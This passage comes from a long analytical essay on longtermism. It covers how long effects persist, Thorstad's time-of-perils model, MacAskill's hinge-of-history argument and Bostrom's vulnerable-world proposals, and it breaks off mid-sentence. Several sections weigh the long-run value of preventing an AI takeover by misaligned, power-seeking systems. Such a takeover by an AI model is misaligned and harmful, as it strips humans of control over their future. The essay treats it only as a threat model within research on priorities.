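| 1 in 1,000 a year | 37% | 0.005% | 1 unit |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 90% | 37% | 10 units |
| 1 in a million a year | 99.9% | 99% | 1,000 units |

The same action is worth 10,000 times as much in the last row as in the first. A constant rate works exactly like the discount rates that economists apply to future money. Tarsney discounts because the effect may not last, so even someone who cares equally about people in every century has to discount this way.

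His full model allows civilization to grow. If people settle space in every direction at a steady speed, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and their resources and population grow roughly in proportion. With this kind of growth from the start, the total benefit is proportional to 1/r⁴ instead of 1/r, so halving the rate multiplies the benefit by sixteen. The discount still always outweighs the growth eventually, because exponential decay is faster than cubic growth in the long run.

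To compare these benefits with public health work, Tarsney asks what $1 million could do. He assumes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by at least one percentage point if it devoted all its labour during that time to the goal. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance by 2 × 10^−14. He thinks this figure is almost certainly far too low, and chose it to be unfavourable to longtermism. The same money spent on health in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life.

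If civilization stays on Earth, with ten billion people living good lives, preventing catastrophes beats health spending only when events that would nullify its long-run effects happen less than about once in 50 million years. If humans instead settle the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around each of 200 billion stars, the break-even rate is about once in 7,400 years. Both calculations count only benefits that begin a thousand years from now.

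The answer depends as much on what money can achieve as on how quickly effects fade. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI safety implies that a dollar changes the odds about 500,000 times as much as Tarsney's deliberately low figure implies. On their smallest estimate of the number of future lives, spread evenly over a million years, nullifying events once in a thousand years would reduce the value of $100 from 100 lives saved to about 0.1. That is still four times as many as malaria nets would save for the same money. If the AI figure is 1,000 times too optimistic, malaria nets would save more.

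Nobody knows the true rate, and being unsure about it favours the longtermist in a slightly uncomfortable way. Suppose that the rate is 99% likely to be one in 1,000 and 1% likely to be one in a million. In the simple case, the expected benefit is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 11 units

About ten of the eleven units come from a possibility with only a 1% chance of being true. Tarsney's overall conclusion is similar. The case for longtermism looks robust if one maximises expected value and doesn't mind relying on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. On some plausible views of the world, though, the case relies heavily on them, and someone who refuses to let such small probabilities govern their choices could reasonably prefer the health spending.

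### What history shows about persistence

Economists have published many studies that seem to show effects lasting for centuries. In a typical study, they compare towns or regions and find that incomes, institutions or attitudes today strongly reflect what those places were like in the distant past. If these findings are right, the effects of the past have washed out much less than one might expect.

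In *The standard errors of persistence*, the economist Morgan Kelly (2019) examined 27 studies of this kind from leading journals and suspected that many of the results were too good to be true. Places near each other tend to be alike, so a hundred neighbouring towns provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated ones. When Kelly generated two unrelated sets of random numbers that varied smoothly across a map, standard tests often found a strong relationship between them, with significance levels that were wrong by several orders of magnitude.

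Suppose a study covers 400 towns, but these form 20 groups whose members are identical in everything the study measures. The study really has 20 observations, so its margin of error should be about 4.5 times as wide (the square root of 20). A t-statistic of 5.1, which looks like overwhelming evidence, should be about 1.1, which is very weak evidence.

According to Kelly's slides for *Understanding Persistence* (2020), six of the 25 studies in a later analysis reported t-statistics above 5.1, and 14 reported t-statistics above 3.3. *Understanding Persistence* reports that when Kelly applied three basic checks for geographical trends, the estimated effects typically fell by more than half and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. Conley and Kelly still thought in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2024) that the unusually strong results might reflect spurious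 correlation.

Anyone who cites this literature as proof of lasting influence should therefore discount it a good deal, but the past may still have had lasting effects. An effect half as large as first reported may still be important, and a result can lose statistical significance because the data are too weak to settle the question.

Persistence over centuries would also fall far short of what the long-run argument needs. An effect that halves every 300 years would be easy to find in historical data, but about 10% of it would remain after a thousand years and about one part in ten billion after ten thousand. That rate of decay corresponds to a nullifying rate of roughly one in 430 a year, which makes the action in the simple case worth less than half a unit. Historians can also pick out customs after seeing which ones survived, whereas a longtermist has to predict which ones will.

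Deliberate attempts to change what people believe have had mixed long-term results. MacAskill's Forethought essay on path-dependence describes the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a small Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 Cathars. Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350 and has not recovered as an organised religion. Mary I of England had less lasting success. She burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but a few years later her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass and penalised people who did not attend Anglican services.

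MacAskill thinks that past instability may be a poor guide to the future. A roulette ball moves unpredictably at first but always settles into a slot. If AGI removes the main causes of political change, as Finnveden and his co-authors argue, the rate r could fall sharply within a few decades, and an arrangement that survived until then might last. Historical evidence cannot test this, because no past society had AGI.

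### If only survival lasts

Many people who worry about the distant future expect the effects of nearly everything to wash out, including dictatorships, wars and changes in moral values, but think extinction is an exception. Nick Bostrom's best-known advice, a rule of thumb called Maxipok, might seem to suit them. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

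In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue that people who hold this position should follow a much narrower rule. If the survival of civilization is the only thing that lasts, the rule should be to maximise the probability that a civilization of human origin survives. They call this rule Max-PS (PS stands for persistence scepticism). The two rules agree about a disease that would end civilization, but not about AI takeover. After a takeover, the AI systems would probably build a civilization, which would be of human origin because humans made the systems. Under Max-PS, a takeover is therefore no loss, even if it kills every human.

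The authors split the long-run benefit of an action into two parts, and their formula also works if the only catastrophe that counts is the end of civilization. Let P be the probability that civilization survives if nobody acts, and K its expected value if it does. If an action changes these to P′ and K′, the gain is

(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K)

The first part is the benefit of making survival more likely, and the second is the benefit of making the surviving civilization better. Someone who thinks that all differences in quality wash out must set the second part to zero. Civilization would continue after a takeover, but under different control, so nearly all of the benefit of preventing one is in the second part.

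Suppose a civilization run by humans would be worth 100 units in the long run. The table shows the gain from cutting each risk by one percentage point.

| Risk | If any successor would be worthless | If successors would be as good as humans in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that ends civilization, with no successor | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Pandemic that kills all humans, with a 75% chance of a successor | 1 unit | 0.25 units |
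| AI takeover, with a successor almost certain | 1 unit | About 0 |

The middle row uses MacAskill's estimates of the chance that another species or aliens would take humanity's place. The last column applies to a person who claims to know nothing about which civilization would do better. In that column, preventing the pandemic keeps a quarter or more of its long-run value, while preventing the takeover keeps almost none.

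This is awkward for the middle position, because AI alignment is the first priority of many people who hold it and the highest priority Toby Ord lists in *The Precipice*. On Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the future's size, AI safety was the only long-run project that beat malaria nets. If the wash-out view removes AI safety, nothing in their table supports strong longtermism on that estimate.

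The same reasoning applies to great-power war. A war might install a cruel world government, but this would matter only for as long as the government's effects lasted. Preventing the war would still have long-run value only to the extent that the war might end civilization, leave survivors who never rebuilt, or make another catastrophe of that kind more likely.

A defender of the middle position could reply that human and AI civilizations would differ much more than any two human civilizations would, enough to make the difference predictable. MacAskill sees no strong reason why someone could predict that difference yet have no view on whether American or Chinese dominance would be worse. I think the reply is better than he allows, because a large difference is easier to predict than a small one. But anyone who makes it gives up the claim that survival is the only thing that lasts, and will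 have to consider other changes in quality case by case.

They could also redefine survival. If AI systems had no conscious experience, a galaxy full of them might contain nobody whose life could go well or badly, which many people would consider equivalent to extinction. A takeover would then be in the same category as the first kind of pandemic. This redefinition works only if they are fairly confident that the AI systems would feel nothing and would never create beings that did.

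Bostrom has also suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations might gradually approach the best possible path. Smaller differences between them would then wash out, but an AI takeover could put civilization on a path that never leads there. This would preserve the original rule, Maxipok, and the case for alignment along with it.

One argument for such convergence is that people soon run out of ways to spend money on themselves, so if their descendants are extremely rich, even those who care only slightly about doing good might spend nearly everything on it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires have no such limit, like the desire to live as long as possible or to be richer than everyone else. People may also be wrong about what is good, and could use a galaxy's resources to build temples to their god. If different groups divided space among themselves, some might use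 their share well and others badly. The future could then have almost any fraction of the value of the best possible future, and a small change in how space was divided could matter for as long as the division lasted.

MacAskill and Assadi themselves reject the wash-out view. They think that, this century, a civilization is at least as likely to enter a state it will almost never leave as it is to go extinct. Their main examples are AGI-enforced institutions and the division of space. If they are right, preventing a takeover regains its long-run value, but so do efforts to influence constitutions, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of other star systems. It is hard to find a view on which alignment matters for the very long run but none of these other things do.

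### A disagreement about what lasts

In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (May 2026), Hutchinson observed that people who once worked on preventing extinction were increasingly worried about small groups of humans seizing extreme power. This puzzled her because extinction seemed a clear case of an event with permanent effects, while most other changes wash out over years or centuries.

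She saw some good reasons for the shift. AI systems understand human requests better than many people expected, so goals completely alien to us seem less likely. AI has also progressed quickly but without a sudden jump to superintelligence, which may give ambitious people time to plan how to control it and governments too little time to stop them. She also thought American political institutions were in a worse state than one might have hoped.

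She suspected that other causes had less to do with evidence. Concentrated power is easier to discuss with the public than extinction, and recent politics has made it more vivid. She was also unsure how AGI would affect persistence. It could let a dictator live forever, but new technology has often overturned the balance of power, and AGI would bring a great deal of it at once.

MacAskill replied the next day that AI safety is mostly about who guides the future, not whether there is one. He gave a probability below 1% that an event by 2100 would prevent Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and above 50% that an event by then would meaningfully affect the long-term value of Earth-originating civilization. He wrote that requiring the effect to be predictable would lower the second figure, but not enough to change his conclusion.

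The first figure is much lower than the 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 that experts gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The two are compatible because MacAskill does not count a disaster if AI systems or another species later reach the stars. A commenter asked whether he had considered mirror life, or technologies that people might invent in the next 75 years. Mirror bacteria are a good challenge to his estimate, since they might also kill the animals from which a new civilization could evolve.

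An event with a 50% chance of happening does not necessarily deserve fifty times as much attention as one with a 1% chance. Suppose an event that stopped life from ever reaching the stars would destroy 100 units of value, and an effort could halve a 1% risk of it. That effort would be worth 0.5 units. Suppose the other event has a 50% chance of happening, and its better outcome is worth 10 units more than its worse one. An effort that made the better outcome ten percentage points more likely if the event happened would also be worth 0.5 units (0.5 × 0.10 × 10 = 0.5), but one that managed only one point would be worth 0.05 units. The comparison therefore depends on how far anyone can influence either event, which nobody has measured.

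MacAskill also argued that the risk of concentrated power is more neglected. He guessed that the effective altruism and AI safety communities devote 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, to AI safety in general as to reducing this risk. This could be a good reason for the next person to work on concentrated power even if AI takeover is the bigger problem.

MacAskill offered a small survey as evidence that priorities had shifted. At the Existential Security Summit in February, 16 participants ranked nine areas in which a highly capable person might work. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first, misaligned, power-seeking AI second, and biological risk fifth. He warned that the sample was tiny and that the people who chose to answer were probably unrepresentative. Participants were also judging where one more person would be most useful, so some could have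 ranked biological risk low because others already work on it. The survey is weak evidence of what longtermists in general think, and almost no evidence of which effects will last.

Other readers questioned whether preventing extinction is such a clear case. Vasco Grilo pointed out that a change can be permanent even if the effort to bring it about has no permanent benefits. Even if the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens lasts forever, the campaigners may only have brought it about 3 to 10 years sooner. Tarsney's fourth condition addresses this by requiring that the worse state would also have lasted if no one had acted. Extinction meets this condition unusually well, because an extinct species does not return.

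Preventing extinction has more trouble meeting the third condition, that the better state must last. Ben Millwood argued that saving humanity has an enormous effect on the distant future only if the risk of extinction later falls and stays extremely low, because otherwise the rescue only delays extinction. People who expect the risk to fall often appeal to space settlement, which would put some humans beyond the reach of any single disaster. But Millwood thought the distances involved might also protect the settlers' ideas and institutions. Another commenter, OscarD, similarly expected the values of the first missions to other galaxies to have a lasting influence. Hutchinson replied that later, faster spacecraft might overtake the first ones.

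She ended up less certain than she began. She still found it very hard to believe that people can predictably change the distant future, but she doubted that intuitions formed in the present world are a good guide to one transformed by superintelligence. She was inclined to give somewhat more weight than before to risks that might not cause extinction, but worried that she was partly following the people around her.

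## Whether a danger avoided now stays avoided

If later centuries are as dangerous as this one, preventing a catastrophe now only delays extinction, as Millwood argued. The philosopher David Thorstad calculates the value of that delay in *High risk, low reward*. The paper challenges the common belief that existential risk is very high and that reducing it therefore matters more than almost anything else.

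### The value of one more century

Thorstad begins with a model that he takes from Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, the risk of extinction is r in every century, and nothing after extinction has any value. Humanity's chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the future is worth

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% a century, the future has an expected value of 4v, where v is the value of one century. Suppose people remove all of this century's risk but can do nothing about later centuries. They are certain to get this century, worth v, and afterwards they have the same prospects as before, worth 4v. The total rises to 5v, a gain of one century's value. If the risk were 2%, removing this century's risk would raise the total from 49v to 50v, also a gain of v.

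In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds f × v, however high the risk r is. The cut raises the chance of survival by f × r, which is larger when the risk is high. But a high risk also means that humanity won't last long afterwards, so getting through this century is worth only v/r. When the two are multiplied, r cancels out, leaving f × v.

Pessimism reduces the value of a cut more if one compares cuts of the same number of percentage points. Lowering the risk from 20% to 19% adds 0.05v, while lowering it from 2% to 1% adds 0.5v. Oddly, someone who expects the danger to stay high forever has less reason to spend money on a one-point cut now than someone who expects it to stay low.

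A century of human life is still worth a great deal. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety imply that spending $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. With ten billion lives in each century and a constant 20% risk per century, that would save an expected 500,000 lives at $2,000 each, about half the cost of saving a life with malaria nets. If their estimate of the risk reduction is ten times too high, malaria nets save more lives per dollar.

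Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions, since the value of a century might grow as populations and living standards rise. The tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first under linear growth, a hundred times as much under quadratic growth, and a thousand times as much under cubic growth, as in Tarsney's model of space settlement. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

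| Growth in value | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth strengthens everyone's case, but it strengthens the optimists' case far more. It also has to start soon to make much difference. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity has only an 11% chance of lasting a thousand years, so a boom in space settlement after that would add little.

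Assuming that people can reduce the risk in every century at once does not help much either. If the risk starts at 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth 0.56v, and even cutting it by nine-tenths is worth only 45v. High lasting risk also limits the value of preventing a dictatorship, or of anything else that would improve later centuries, because there will be few of them. Making every century 10% better is worth 0.4v at a constant risk of 20%, and about 100v at 0.1%.

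### The time of perils

Most people who worry about existential risk think it will fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity gets through the current period. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this period a time of perils, in which a civilization has the technology to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. Ord calls this lasting low risk existential security.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000v, counting the century itself. An 80% chance of that is worth 800v, so removing this century's risk gains 200v, compared with v under constant risk. If this century's risk were 40%, removing it would gain 400v. Pessimism about the present therefore strengthens the case, which is weakened only by pessimism about later centuries.

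The dangerous period also has to be short. The next table, from Thorstad's paper, shows how the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth depends on how long the risk stays at 20% before it falls.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
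| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same chance every day for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving the weekend and should work hard to improve those odds. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do today, and might as well enjoy the time left.

The usual estimates of humanity's future already assume something like the time of perils. Thornley's figure of 10^14 future people depends on a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, Ord's estimate for this century, humanity would have a 0.1% chance of lasting about 3,800 years.

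Removing this century's risk can still be worth a lot even if the risk probably won't fall later. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it drops to 0.1% after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. Removing this century's risk is then worth 0.1 × 200v + 0.9 × v, or about 21v. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years.

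According to the reply, even a constant risk might be much lower than people assume. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year, which Yew-Kwang Ng, another economist, considers at least ten times too high. Annual risks of 0.1% and 0.01% imply average futures of 1,000 and 10,000 years. Someone who finds the two equally credible should expect 5,500 years, equivalent to a constant annual risk of 0.018%, which is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

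### Wiser institutions

Sagan thought the danger came from power growing faster than wisdom. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, even if individuals do not. Thorstad objects that neither explains why humanity should become wiser soon or how that would reduce the risk enough. A country with 5% of the world's population that cares only about its own citizens already considers a twentieth of the harm. A world government would therefore have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent a catastrophe, and Thorstad thinks pessimists need a change many times larger. Governments could also appoint commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

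The limit of twenty is less convincing for great-power war. A united world would have no rival great powers to go to war, whether or not its government cared about the harm. Unity could also end the race between countries to build more powerful AI, but it would help less against engineered pathogens if a small group could make one in secret.

### Economic growth

The most precise argument for a time of perils comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which society divides its workers between producing consumer goods and producing safety. The risk at any time is

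risk = δ × C^ε × H^(−β)

where C is consumption, H is the output of the safety sector, and δ, ε and β are constants. If ε and β are both 1, doubling consumption doubles the risk and doubling safety halves it. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they should move workers into safety. If safety quadruples each time consumption doubles, the risk halves each time, and after ten doublings it is about a thousandth of what it was. The risk may rise for a while before it falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have proposed a similar one for pollution.

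The risk is not guaranteed to fall. If ε were 2, society would have to quadruple safety each time consumption doubled to keep the risk constant. Aschenbrenner concedes that an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert if the risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research soon yields much less.

Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he doubts that consumption is the main danger. The risks that worry pessimists most come from new technology, which both sectors of the model use, so results about consumption may not apply to it. Safety research can also be dangerous. Ord, for example, opposes developing ways to deflect asteroids because people could use them to steer one towards the Earth. The model also describes what a society would do if it used its resources optimally, but real countries all benefit from global safety and would each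 prefer somebody else to pay for it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that growth also helps because a faster-growing civilization spends less time at each level of technology. Suppose one level carries a 1% risk of catastrophe every year. Spending a century there gives a 63% chance of catastrophe, and spending fifty years gives 39%. This argument doesn't depend on governments choosing wisely, but it does depend on the danger coming from living with a technology. If the danger came from inventing it, faster growth would bring the same inventions sooner and leave the total risk unchanged.

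A revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), finds that risk is typically lowest when the growth rate is above zero, and that this rate may be high. This is a good reply to the view that stopping technological progress would be safe, since some dangerous technologies already exist. But even if growth is safer than stagnation, the risk could still be far too high for humanity to have a long future.

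Economic growth probably protects most against pandemics, because richer countries can afford better vaccines and monitoring, although it also makes biotechnology cheaper for attackers. It protects least against war. Carl Shulman, in a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, argues that however rich their citizens become, governments will spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. Countries racing to build AI have the same reason to take risks.

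### Settling space

Settlements on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, because such disasters are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes this century at about one in 10,000 and the total at one in six, so eliminating natural risks would remove less than a thousandth of the total.

A self-sufficient colony would do more against a pandemic. The voyage to Mars takes months, long enough for many infections to become obvious, and the colonists could refuse to let a ship land. Thorstad asks why scientists able to kill everyone on Earth could not also send their pathogen to other planets. His objection is fair for a deliberate attack but weaker for a laboratory accident. Isolated communities on Earth already provide some of the same protection much more cheaply.

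A colony might also survive a nuclear war that it stayed out of, though some writers fear that settling space would cause new conflicts. A colony would be little help against hostile AI systems that already controlled the Earth, since they could build spacecraft too. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but humanity will not be able to build them for many millennia. If the risk of extinction stayed at 20% a century, humanity would probably be extinct by then.

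### Protective AI

*High risk, low reward* leaves out the argument that many people worried about AI find most persuasive. According to Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice*, they think misaligned AI is the main source of the present danger and well-aligned AI would deal with most of the other sources. In Shulman's version, listed in the forum entry *Time of perils*, aligned AI could block misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He expects the world to move between unstable situations until it reaches a stable one.

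This argument does not need a date by which the danger will end. Suppose that in each century there is a 20% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of reaching lasting safety, and a 70% chance of neither. Humanity then has a one in three chance of eventually becoming safe. If people remove this century's risk of extinction, the chance rises to

0.10 + 0.90 × 1/3 = 0.40

or 40%. If lasting safety is worth about 1,000v, the extra 6.7 percentage points are worth about 67v.

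Protective AI is the only one of the four proposals that could greatly reduce all three risks. It could watch laboratories for dangerous pathogens, verify that rival powers were keeping agreements, and detect other AI systems trying to seize control. It is also the most speculative. Rethink Priorities thinks at least one version deserves so little credence that relying on it alone would mean basing decisions on probabilities below 1%. Protective AI could also reduce the risk of takeover only after engineers had built powerful AI systems without causing a takeover.

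### What else would become permanent

Most of these routes to safety would preserve more than human life. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need an average risk of about one in 14 million per century, so its protection could almost never fail. If the protection lapsed in one century in every hundred, and the risk returned to 20% each time, the average would be 0.2% per century, and humanity could expect to last only about 500 more centuries.

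An institution that reliable would have to survive every change of ruler and belief. AI police that could enforce a ban on biological weapons for billions of years could also enforce a constitution, or one family's rule, for just as long. Distance between the stars needs no maintenance, but, as Millwood pointed out, it might protect the settlers' ideas and institutions as well as their lives.

It is therefore hard to hold that extinction is the only event with lasting effects. This view requires the risk of extinction to fall and stay low. Anyone who expects AI-enforced treaties or space settlement to keep it low has to explain why these would not also keep whoever holds power in place. If they would, preventing an AI takeover or a war that installs a permanent tyranny could matter for as long as preventing extinction.

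Lasting safety might not require fixed politics or values. If safety came mainly from wealth, politics could still change, although every later society would have to keep paying for protection. Space settlements might also survive while their values drifted. After a million years, the mix of values across thousands of settlements might depend very little on who sent the first ships. This second possibility is consistent, but it requires most settlements to be safe from one another's disasters and unable or unwilling to use AI to preserve their own values.

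A safer future could also be one that few people would want. Suppose a world government reduced the risk of extinction to 0.1% a century, but life under it was worth only a tenth as much as life in a free world. On Thorstad's model, that future would be worth about 100v, compared with 4v for a free world with a constant risk of 20% a century. If life under the government were slightly worse than nothing, at −0.1v a century, the total would be about −100v, because the low risk of extinction would make that life last so long.

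### Whether the present is unusually influential

If the danger is temporary, people alive now might be able to affect the future more than almost anyone who comes later. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the present period the hinge of history. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues that people today are quite unlikely to be among the most influential who will ever live. By influence he means how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount directly, without investing it first. Money invested at 5% above inflation would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so an altruist who expects better opportunities later has a strong reason to save.

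MacAskill starts by assuming that, before looking at any evidence, people should treat themselves as randomly chosen from everyone who will ever live. If there are 100 trillion people to come, a person's chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million. Evidence could raise that chance to one in ten only if it were about ten million times as likely to appear when the person is in that group as when they are not. For a good randomized trial that just reaches statistical significance, the equivalent ratio is about three.

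He also finds the claim suspicious, as he would a supposedly shuffled pack of cards dealt in perfect order. A mistake in the reasoning is more likely than such a coincidence, and earlier generations made similar mistakes. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si told his ruler that the chance to unite the country was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". In an earlier forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill supposes that people in one century out of a hundred would have had equally impressive evidence, in which case such evidence could make the claim at most a hundred times more likely.

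Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that Parfit meant a time when survival is in doubt, whereas MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that civilization will last long enough to spread through the galaxy. If people knew it would last that long, they would have no reason to worry about extinction.

The starting probability should then be the average of 1/N over the possible futures, where N is the number of people to come, in millions, and not 1 divided by the average N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation, which Mogensen puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last. If it is, one person in 7,700 is among the million most influential. This possibility alone makes the starting probability at least one in 77,000, over ten trillion times higher than the lowest figure MacAskill gives.

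But nearly all of that extra probability comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. MacAskill had already explained, in a 2020 note on his forum post, that he was asking whether this century is both the most influential one and an early part of an enormous future. Someone who thinks that acting wisely now would probably secure such a future has to give a fair probability to both claims being true together. Mogensen's correction supports the idea that this is a dangerous time more than the idea that getting through it would secure humanity's future.

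MacAskill's other argument is that influence has been increasing. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, knew almost no way to affect the distant future, and had moral views that most people now find appalling. They would have done better to pass their money on to us. Even in 1970, nobody had described nuclear winter. If knowledge keeps improving, our descendants should be able to spend our money better than we can.

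Mogensen thinks this depends on an unclear line between spending and investing. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investing but apparently counts changing a society's values as spending, although the two often overlap. The trend might also be irrelevant to the choice between spending and investing. If investing had always done exactly as much good as spending, and both had become more effective over time, the improvement in spending would be no reason to prefer investing.

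MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual. Humanity still lives on one planet, almost everyone can communicate with everyone else, and the economy is growing far too fast to continue for long. If it grew at even 2% a year for 10,000 years, output would reach 10^19 times today's total for every atom in the galaxy. If the decisive inventions are likely to come during rapid growth, the most influential people may well live in the next few thousand years, but he doubts that this singles out the people alive now.

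The advice to save is also weaker than it sounds. In his forum post, MacAskill says that even a 0.1% chance of living at the most influential time might justify large efforts to reduce existential risk now. He later estimated that some event before 2100 will more likely than not affect civilization's long-term value. That is compatible with his doubts about whether this is the most influential time, because a later century could matter even more. But if an AI takeover or a permanent dictatorship happens by 2100, a fund set up today to be spent in 2226 will be too late to prevent it.

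## When preventing a catastrophe closes off futures

People could settle civilization's course through something they do to protect themselves. Some ways of reducing extinction risk would also make a flawed political order more likely to last.

### Technologies that ordinary governments could not control

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. The secret would have leaked eventually, and no government could have removed all the glass and batteries from circulation. Bostrom thinks humanity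 was lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In it, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing terrible crimes, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

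If a black ball made mass destruction easy, the police would have to be almost perfect. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit such an act whatever the punishment. Among eight billion people, that is at least 8,000. If each of them tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99%, the world would still lose 80 cities. He therefore describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software looks for suspicious behaviour, and human officers decide whether to step in. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output.

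Engineered pathogens are the clearest case for such policing. Every country would need it, because a pathogen released in one country that refused could kill billions of people elsewhere. Bostrom thinks global governance matters more than such policing for preventing war. If a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first, states would probably need a higher authority to restrain them, and the same authority could regulate a race to develop AI. Better domestic surveillance might even make war worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their citizens.

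Bostrom sets a low bar for "devastation", counting any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of the world's output for over a decade. Today, 15% of the population would be about 1.2 billion people. Most people would accept a lot of surveillance to prevent that many deaths. But doing so could be worse for the distant future, because civilization would probably recover from a disaster of that size and might never escape a world police state.

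### Caplan's warning

Bostrom acknowledges that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a pernicious ideology or interest group captured it, people might never get to try an alternative. Even a surveillance system that governments built and kept switched off would be "turnkey totalitarianism". But he doubts that governments could safely wait to build one until they needed it. The superpowers disarmed only partly after decades in fear of nuclear war, and a blogger who explained how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon might leave only hours or days to respond. Building the system carefully in calm times might also keep governments from rushing into a reckless version during a crisis.

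He reaches no overall verdict on whether the world should move in this direction. His argument does not require the higher authority to be democratic or even legitimate. In theory, a single superpower that could impose its will in an emergency would be enough. The need for security is therefore a reason to want somebody in control, but it does not determine who that should be.

On Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan quotes his own book chapter on totalitarianism, in which he gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He fears that exaggerated worries about doom could become the rationale for a world government, and that uniting against threats to humanity might be more dangerous than the threats.

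His reasoning, from an earlier Econlib post (2005), is that totalitarian states can keep up with freer rivals only by exposing their future leaders to outside influences that weaken the leaders' faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that its subjects also could not "vote with their feet", because they would have nowhere else to go.

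Caplan's 5% is a guess made long before modern AI. Spread evenly over ten centuries, it comes to about 0.5% a century, and he says he has never lost sleep over the possibility. *Stable totalitarianism*, a forum overview, stresses that such a regime would have to do several unlikely things, first dominating much of the world and then entrenching itself. A world government created to prevent catastrophes would already have taken the first step, so the chance of lasting tyranny could be much higher in a world that had one.

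### The Strong World Government case

A world government could make the future worse without becoming a tyranny. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical case in which advanced biological weapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone. In this case, forming a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. But it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

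Suppose the future is worth 1 if humanity survives without the world government and 0 if humanity goes extinct. The table uses invented numbers to add a third option, in which governments adopt narrower controls.

| Choice | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 99% | 1 | 0.99 |
| Strong world government | 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
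| Narrower controls | 99.6% | 0.999 | 0.995 |

MacAskill and Assadi's two-part formula shows where the loss comes from. MacAskill and Assadi call the part that comes from changing the chance of existential catastrophe the action's existential impact, and the part that comes from changing the future's value without one its trajectory impact. For the world government, the sum is

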